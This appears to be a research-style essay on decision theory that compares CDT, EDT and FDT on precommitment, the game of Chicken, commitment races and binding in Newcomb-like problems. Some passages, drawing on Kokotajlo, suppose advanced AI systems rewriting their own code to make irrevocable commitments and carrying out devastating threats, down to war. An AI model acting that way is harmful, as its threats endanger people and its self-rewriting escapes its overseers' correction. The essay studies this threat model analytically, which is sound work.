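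This is a good reason to doubt that everyday trust supports FDT, but it doesn't make demons more common. The commenter seems right that people reward predicted honesty more often than predicted greed. But a company that wants a ruthless negotiator may hire the applicant who seems least likely to pass up money. The balance could also differ for an agent that mostly meets opponents, who look for people they can push around.

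### When rivals can bind themselves too

Unlike the predictor and the demon, which follow fixed rules, a rival has its own aims and may be able to bind itself first. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI gains by binding itself to refuse because the researcher can still choose not to release her virus. If she had already bound herself to release it whatever the AI did, the AI's commitment would only make it lose more.

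The standard example of such a contest is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The following payoffs are based on a version from Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Each cell gives Alice's payoff followed by Bob's:

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice drives on | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

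If Alice locks her steering wheel and Bob sees her do it, he does best to swerve and lose 1 rather than crash and lose 10. Alice then loses nothing. If Bob locks his wheel first, their positions are reversed. If both lock their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability b that Bob has already locked his wheel. Suppose also that if she waits to find out and he hasn't, they will both swerve. Waiting gives her an expected payoff of −b − 0.5(1 − b), and locking gives −10b. Locking is better only if b is below 1/19, or about 5.3%.

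Now suppose she expects Bob to lock his wheel as soon as he gets the chance. If she waits, she will have to swerve and lose 1, whether or not he has already locked it. Locking her own wheel is therefore better whenever b is below 10%. The fear of being second makes her accept almost twice the risk of a crash. Bob's calculation is the same, so if each thinks there is an 8% chance that the other has already locked the wheel, both lock theirs and crash.

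### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could happen on a much larger scale. He considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Unless they care enough about their reputations, each gains by committing before the others do.

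In this race, who commits "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that knows its rival has locked the wheel will give way, so it can be better off committing before it finds out. The agents would do better collectively if they learned about each other before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows less.

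Kokotajlo worries most about advanced AI systems that can rewrite themselves. He imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their resolutions commit them to a war.

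The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose two systems have $100 to divide, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use the whole sum, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If the first has bound itself to insist on $66.67 and the second to punish any demand above $50, they will fail to agree and get nothing, even though both meant to be fair.

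Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might carry out devastating threats even though people seldom do. A system could make an irrevocable commitment by changing its code, and others might be able to verify it. Some systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and concern for their reputations may not restrain them enough. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and he doesn't think disaster is the default outcome. But he recalls that when he first learned about updateless decision theories, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

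A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), originally argued that a superintelligent system could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

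### Commitments that an agent can revise

Macé and colleagues propose that agents should be able to revise commitments they made before they had thought of every relevant possibility. An agent can overlook some possibilities entirely as well as misjudge how likely others are, and it is likely to overlook more the earlier it binds itself.

They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a perfect predictor. The predictor moves first, and drives on only if he foresees that Alice would then swerve. If Alice is certain to drive on whatever he does, he swerves and she loses nothing. But some opponents, whom Macé and colleagues call "crazy", drive on regardless. If a fraction c of opponents are crazy, Alice loses 10c on average if her policy is always to drive on, and 1 if her policy is to swerve whenever the opponent drives on. She should therefore adopt the first policy only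 if c is below 10%.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents and commits to driving on. When her opponent does the same, which she had thought impossible, she realizes that some opponents may be crazy. Macé and colleagues distinguish two responses. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her original policy. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If that probability is 20%, she swerves.

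An open-minded agent is still updateless in one respect. Alice swerves because, with 20% of opponents crazy, she should have adopted a policy of swerving in the first place, not because she now thinks this particular opponent is probably crazy.

Rational opponents can exploit this. A predictor who foresees that Alice will swerve after thinking of crazy opponents will drive on to make her think of them. On average, she then loses 1 with the open-minded policy, compared with 2 if she always drives on. If only crazy opponents drove on, the open-minded policy would lose her just 0.2, so the other 0.8 comes from rational opponents exploiting it.

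Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that revises its commitments except where doing so would let others exploit it. Because of that exception, the agent never swerves in this game, so it crashes into every crazy opponent. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit, and show that in general no agent can always avoid exploitation and still follow the policy it would now judge best to have followed from the start.

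That preference seems right for Alice, since a crash is much worse than swerving. But revisable commitments don't help an agent that thought of crazy opponents and wrongly put their share at 1%. Macé and colleagues suggest that such an agent should perhaps be able to revise its commitment if it discovers a better way to set its initial probabilities, but they leave this open. A commitment deters rivals less when the agent has more grounds for revising it.

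### Does any of the three theories avoid the race?

A causal agent closely resembles the agents Kokotajlo describes. It locks its steering wheel if it thinks it can do so before its rival, and it swerves once it knows its rival's wheel is locked. An evidential agent also swerves once it knows this.

The theories can recommend different things when an agent doesn't yet know what its rival has done. Suppose two drivers are exact copies. As in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, evidential and functional agents take the link between the two choices into account, so they compare −10 for locking the wheel with −0.5 for leaving it unlocked, and leave it unlocked. A causal agent may lock its wheel and crash into its copy.

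This helps only if the rivals reason alike. The two systems with different standards of fairness might both follow FDT, because FDT doesn't tell agents how to divide a surplus. If each adopts its standard before learning the other's, they can still end up at war.

In Chicken, a functional agent can commit itself without locking its wheel, but this works only against some rivals. The agent can drive on if its rival would predict this and swerve. But a rival who locked his wheel without studying the agent isn't responding to its decision procedure, so the agent should swerve. Rivals who know this have a reason to commit themselves before studying the agent. Their commitment arguably still depends on the agent's procedure, because they expect agents of its kind to give way. FDT's proponents haven't explained how to settle such questions in general.

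Becoming updateless doesn't end the race either. Kokotajlo compares it to making a large number of commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs before it commits, so it still has to decide how long to think first, while its rivals may be deciding the same thing.

### The same theory with different expectations

If the three kinds of agent agree about which problems they will meet, they also agree about which disposition is best to have beforehand. Suppose that each expects one encounter, which will be either Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, with 99% accuracy in both. The most that each would pay to bind itself is:

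| Chance of the original problem | Best disposition there | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Take one box | $489,250 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | Take both boxes | $0 | $490,250 | $0 |

When Newcomb's Revenge is more likely, the evidential agent is the one that needs binding. Without binding, it would take one box in the original problem, and the demon would foresee this. The functional agent pays nothing in either row because it already chooses its policy using the same probabilities.

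Two causal agents can disagree completely about whether to bind themselves if one expects the case in the first row and the other expects the case in the second. Causal decision theory can't settle the disagreement, because it takes their beliefs as given. Each would agree more with an evidential or functional agent that shared its expectations than with the other causal agent.

Agreement between the theories is harder to reach for rivals than for predictors with fixed rules. In a game of Chicken, a causal agent that expects fewer than one in ten of its opponents to drive on regardless will bind itself to drive on, if the others can foresee this and give way. But its opponents may be making the same estimate about it. If many agents bind themselves because they expect few stubborn opponents, such opponents will become common.

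## What should an agent do if it is unsure which theory is right, or whether it is too late?

An agent that knows exactly which predictors it will meet may still hesitate to bind itself, because it may not know which decision theory is right. In the standard Newcomb problem, this uncertainty matters only if the predictor already has her information. The table shows the expected gain from being bound to take one box rather than left to take both, according to the theory at the top of each column.

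| Binding | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $979,000 | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| Late | −$1,000 | $979,000 | $979,000 |

In the first row, being bound is worth $979,000 however the agent divides its confidence among the theories. In the second row, the agent's choice depends on that division, because late binding is a small loss under CDT and a gain of almost $1 million under the other two theories.

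The two large figures in the second row assume that the agent hasn't yet learned the forecast and that the predictor could foresee whether the agent would bind itself. If the predictor couldn't foresee this, late binding costs the agent $1,000 according to all three theories, so uncertainty about which theory is right again makes no difference to what the agent should do.

### Averaging the theories

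An agent that gets a late offer could follow the theory it finds most probable. If it is unsure whether CDT or EDT is right, it would then decline the offer at 51% confidence in CDT but accept at 49%. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) instead proposes that the agent work out the value of each option under each theory, then average those values, weighted by its confidence in each theory.

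The average makes sense only if a dollar counts the same under each theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that it does, because CDT and EDT take the agent's values as given and disagree only about which probabilities to use. They also apply their argument to uncertainty between CDT and FDT.

Let e be the agent's combined confidence in EDT and FDT, with the rest in CDT. Late binding is then worth

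e × $979,000 − (1 − e) × $1,000 = e × $980,000 − $1,000

which is positive if e is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% confident in CDT should therefore accept late binding, which is worth $8,800 to it on average.

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may contain a thousand times as much as the transparent one. In Retro Blackmail, the amounts at stake are closer. Once the researcher has the original code, accepting the rewrite saves $100 million according to EDT and FDT. According to CDT, it costs $50 million if the agent is sure that the researcher's instance of the agent will decline. In that case, the agent should accept only if e is above one third.

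MacAskill and colleagues describe two versions of Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected value under one theory. In the first, the transparent box is empty. Late binding to one-box costs nothing under CDT and gains $980,000 under EDT, so an agent with any confidence in EDT has a reason to accept it. In the second, the transparent box contains $980,000. If the predictor examines agents after the offer, bound and unbound agents both expect $990,000, so early binding gains nothing. Late binding also gains nothing under EDT, but it costs $980,000 under CDT. An agent with any confidence in CDT should therefore turn down a late offer, and also one whose timing it can't determine.

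These cases strongly support some kind of averaging. An agent that is 90% confident in the theory that ranks the options equally loses nothing by that theory's standards if it follows the other theory.

The stakes can be higher if the agent cares about other people. Suppose that a hundred altruistic agents who reason alike separately get the same late offer. Under EDT, one agent's acceptance is evidence that all hundred will accept, so accepting is worth $97.9 million. Under CDT, accepting still costs only the $1,000 that this agent leaves behind. An agent that averages over the two theories should then accept even if its confidence in EDT is only about one in 98,000. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists who are unsure which theory is right should usually act as EDT recommends. A causal theorist might reject averaging because it gives far too much influence to a faint doubt.

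An agent can also be unsure whether to average over the theories. If it gives some weight to the rule of following its favourite theory instead, it needs a further rule to choose between the two, and it may be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. An agent that can bind itself early without loss doesn't need that solution, since any sensible rule will select an option that every theory recommends.

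The same authors imagine a book from the year 10,000 that conclusively proves which decision theory is correct. They think it would be reckless not to pay $5 to read it before a Newcomb problem in which lives are at stake. The book is worth nothing to an agent deciding whether to accept free early binding, because it can't change the decision. But if the offer comes late, an agent that is evenly split between CDT and EDT and averages them will bind itself unless it reads the book. There is a 50% chance that the book supports CDT and saves the agent $1,000, so reading it is worth $500.

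### How likely must it be that there is still time?

A causal agent may be certain of its theory but unsure whether the predictor has examined it yet. Let r be the probability that she doesn't yet have her information. If the agent binds itself, it gives up the $1,000 in either case. If she doesn't have her information, binding also raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000. If she already has it, binding changes nothing in the opaque box. By CDT's standards, binding is therefore worth

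r × $980,000 − $1,000

and the agent should bind itself if r is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%.

Suppose a friend who is right about such things 99% of the time says the examination is over. The agent should still bind itself, because the 1% chance that the friend is wrong makes binding worth $8,800. EDT and FDT recommend binding whatever the value of r, provided the predictor could foresee the binding.

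Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, finds a similar threshold in Newcomb's problem, which he treats as a game where the agent is unsure of the order of moves. A risk-neutral agent takes one box if it assigns a high enough probability to the relevant order, and takes both otherwise.

The break-even probability for binding rests on several assumptions:

- Binding is free. At a price of $100,000, r has to be above 101,000/980,000, or about 10.3%.
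- The predictor is equally accurate about bound and unbound agents. If she is right about both 60% of the time, binding raises the chance of a full box by only 20 percentage points, and r has to be above 0.5%. If she can't detect the binding at all, it is never worthwhile.
- The agent would otherwise take both boxes.
- Every dollar matters equally. Someone who urgently needs $1,000 would want r to be higher.
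- Binding has no effect on the agent's other encounters, such as a meeting with the demon in Newcomb's Revenge.

A predictor may already have some of her information, such as an old file on the agent, and plan to collect the rest in a short interview tomorrow. By CDT's standards, the agent should then bind itself if doing so would raise the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If binding would cause the interview to change the forecast from two-boxing to one-boxing in one case out of a hundred, it is worth $9,000 on average.

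The break-even values of r and e are the same, because in both calculations the agent accepts a loss of $1,000 for some chance that binding is worth $980,000. An agent with both kinds of doubt can combine them. By the averaging rule, binding is worth

[r + (1 − r) × e] × $980,000 − $1,000

If r is 0.05% and e is 0.06%, neither doubt would justify binding on its own, but together they make it worth about $78.

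### A commitment that depends on the date

An agent could commit itself to "one-box only if the predictor learned about me after now". A causal agent prefers this to an unconditional commitment to one-box, for the same reason that Son-of-CDT has its exception clause. If the predictor's information turns out to predate the commitment, the agent can take both boxes and gain another $1,000.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the information is new, and that the agent will find out which it is before it chooses. The expected gains over staying unbound and taking both boxes are:

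| Commitment | CDT | EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|
| One-box only if the information is new | $489,500 | $489,500 |
| One-box in every case | $489,000 | $979,000 |

Either commitment is better than none under all three theories, but which one is better depends on the theory. The condition is worth $500 under CDT, but under EDT and FDT it costs $489,500 because a predictor with old information will have foreseen that the agent would include the condition and then take both boxes.

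This dispute arises even though the agent commits itself before it meets the predictor. The theories seemed to agree when the only choice was between a one-boxing device and no device. A more flexible device lets the agent treat the two cases differently, and the theories disagree about one of them. An agent that averages the theories should choose the unconditional commitment as long as e is above about 0.1%. If the agent instead follows its favourite theory, and that theory is CDT, it should choose the conditional commitment.

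### Can the agent verify the date?

The conditional commitment is useful only if the agent can later tell how old the predictor's information is. A dated copy of the agent's code might prove that the predictor had some information before the commitment, but not that she learned nothing afterward. To take both boxes safely, the agent would need to know that her forecast used nothing newer, which is much harder to establish, especially if she keeps her methods secret.

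A wiki article on precommitment by Chris_Leong and others points out that the predictor must also be able to read the commitment. With the conditional version, she has to understand the condition and foresee how the agent will judge her information. If she foresees that the agent will mistake new information for old, she will leave the box empty.

Such mistakes are as expensive here as they are for Son-of-CDT, but they matter less if the agent rarely meets a predictor with new information. Suppose the agent always recognises old information, but mistakes new information for old with probability f. By CDT's standards, the condition is then worth including if

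(1 − r) × $1,000 > r × f × $979,000

If r is only 1%, the agent can afford to misjudge new information about 10% of the time.

An opponent may also try to deceive the agent about the date. Suppose a causal AI rewrites itself to refuse blackmail, except by someone whose copy of its code is older than the rewrite. A blackmailer with a newer copy can profit by making that copy look old, because the AI will then pay. She may not need to lie if she can find an old backup of the original code.

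If the agent can't tell old information from new, the conditional commitment is useless, because the agent will have the same evidence in front of the boxes in both cases and so will do the same thing. It therefore has to choose between always taking one box and always taking both. By CDT's standards, it should bind itself unconditionally if r is above 0.1%, as EDT and FDT also recommend. A causal agent that can't verify the date therefore agrees more closely with EDT and FDT than one that can.

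### Binding as insurance

An agent that is undecided on Sunday may not know what it will do on Thursday. It might favour EDT on Sunday, then meet a persuasive argument for two-boxing on Wednesday. It can guard against changing its mind by binding itself beforehand.

Hansson, in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes two ways of planning a series of decisions. Someone in full control of her future choices can treat the series as one decision and then follow the plan. Someone without full control should base each decision on the different ways she might act later, perhaps giving each a probability. An agent unsure which decision theory is right lacks full control, even if it has excellent willpower, because it may sincerely change its mind about what is rational.

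How much this insurance is worth depends on how likely the agent is to take both boxes without it. That in turn depends on how it deals with uncertainty as well as on which theory it favours. Consider three people who are each 30% confident in CDT and 70% confident in EDT:

- The first expects to settle on one theory by Thursday, with a 30% chance that it will be CDT. She should pay up to 0.3 × $979,000 = $293,700 to be bound.
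- The second will average the two theories on Thursday. He will take one box, since he needs only about 0.1% confidence in EDT to do so, and has no reason to pay for binding unless he might stop averaging.
- The third will follow whichever theory she finds more probable. She will take one box if her views stay the same, but if her confidence in CDT could rise above 50%, she should pay for insurance against that.

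People may be more inclined to weigh the stakes under each theory than they realise. MacAskill and colleagues report an experiment in which participants were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem when more was at stake according to EDT than according to CDT.

Binding is worth these amounts as insurance only if the predictor can foresee a change of mind. If the predictor learns from Monday's examination only that someone currently favours one-boxing, it will fill the box. If an argument then persuades her on Wednesday to take both boxes, she ends up $1,000 richer. Binding protects her against changes of mind that the predictor can anticipate, such as those that follow from doubts she already has.

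At a price of $5, almost any undecided person should buy the insurance, because even a one-in-100,000 chance of taking both boxes makes it worth $9.79. A price of $100,000 divides the theories again. Someone who will certainly follow CDT on Thursday would gain far more than she pays, but someone who will certainly follow EDT or FDT would waste the money. An undecided person should buy if the chance that she will take both boxes is above 10.2%. To estimate that chance, she has to predict which theory will persuade her, which she didn't need to do when binding was free.

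Waiting until she has made up her mind may also be expensive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the examination will happen tonight, and a 30% chance that she will take both boxes if she stays unbound. By CDT's standards, putting off a free commitment until tomorrow costs her about $29,400, because the commitment may then come too late to affect the forecast. By EDT's and FDT's standards, waiting costs her nothing if the predictor can foresee that she will bind herself tomorrow.
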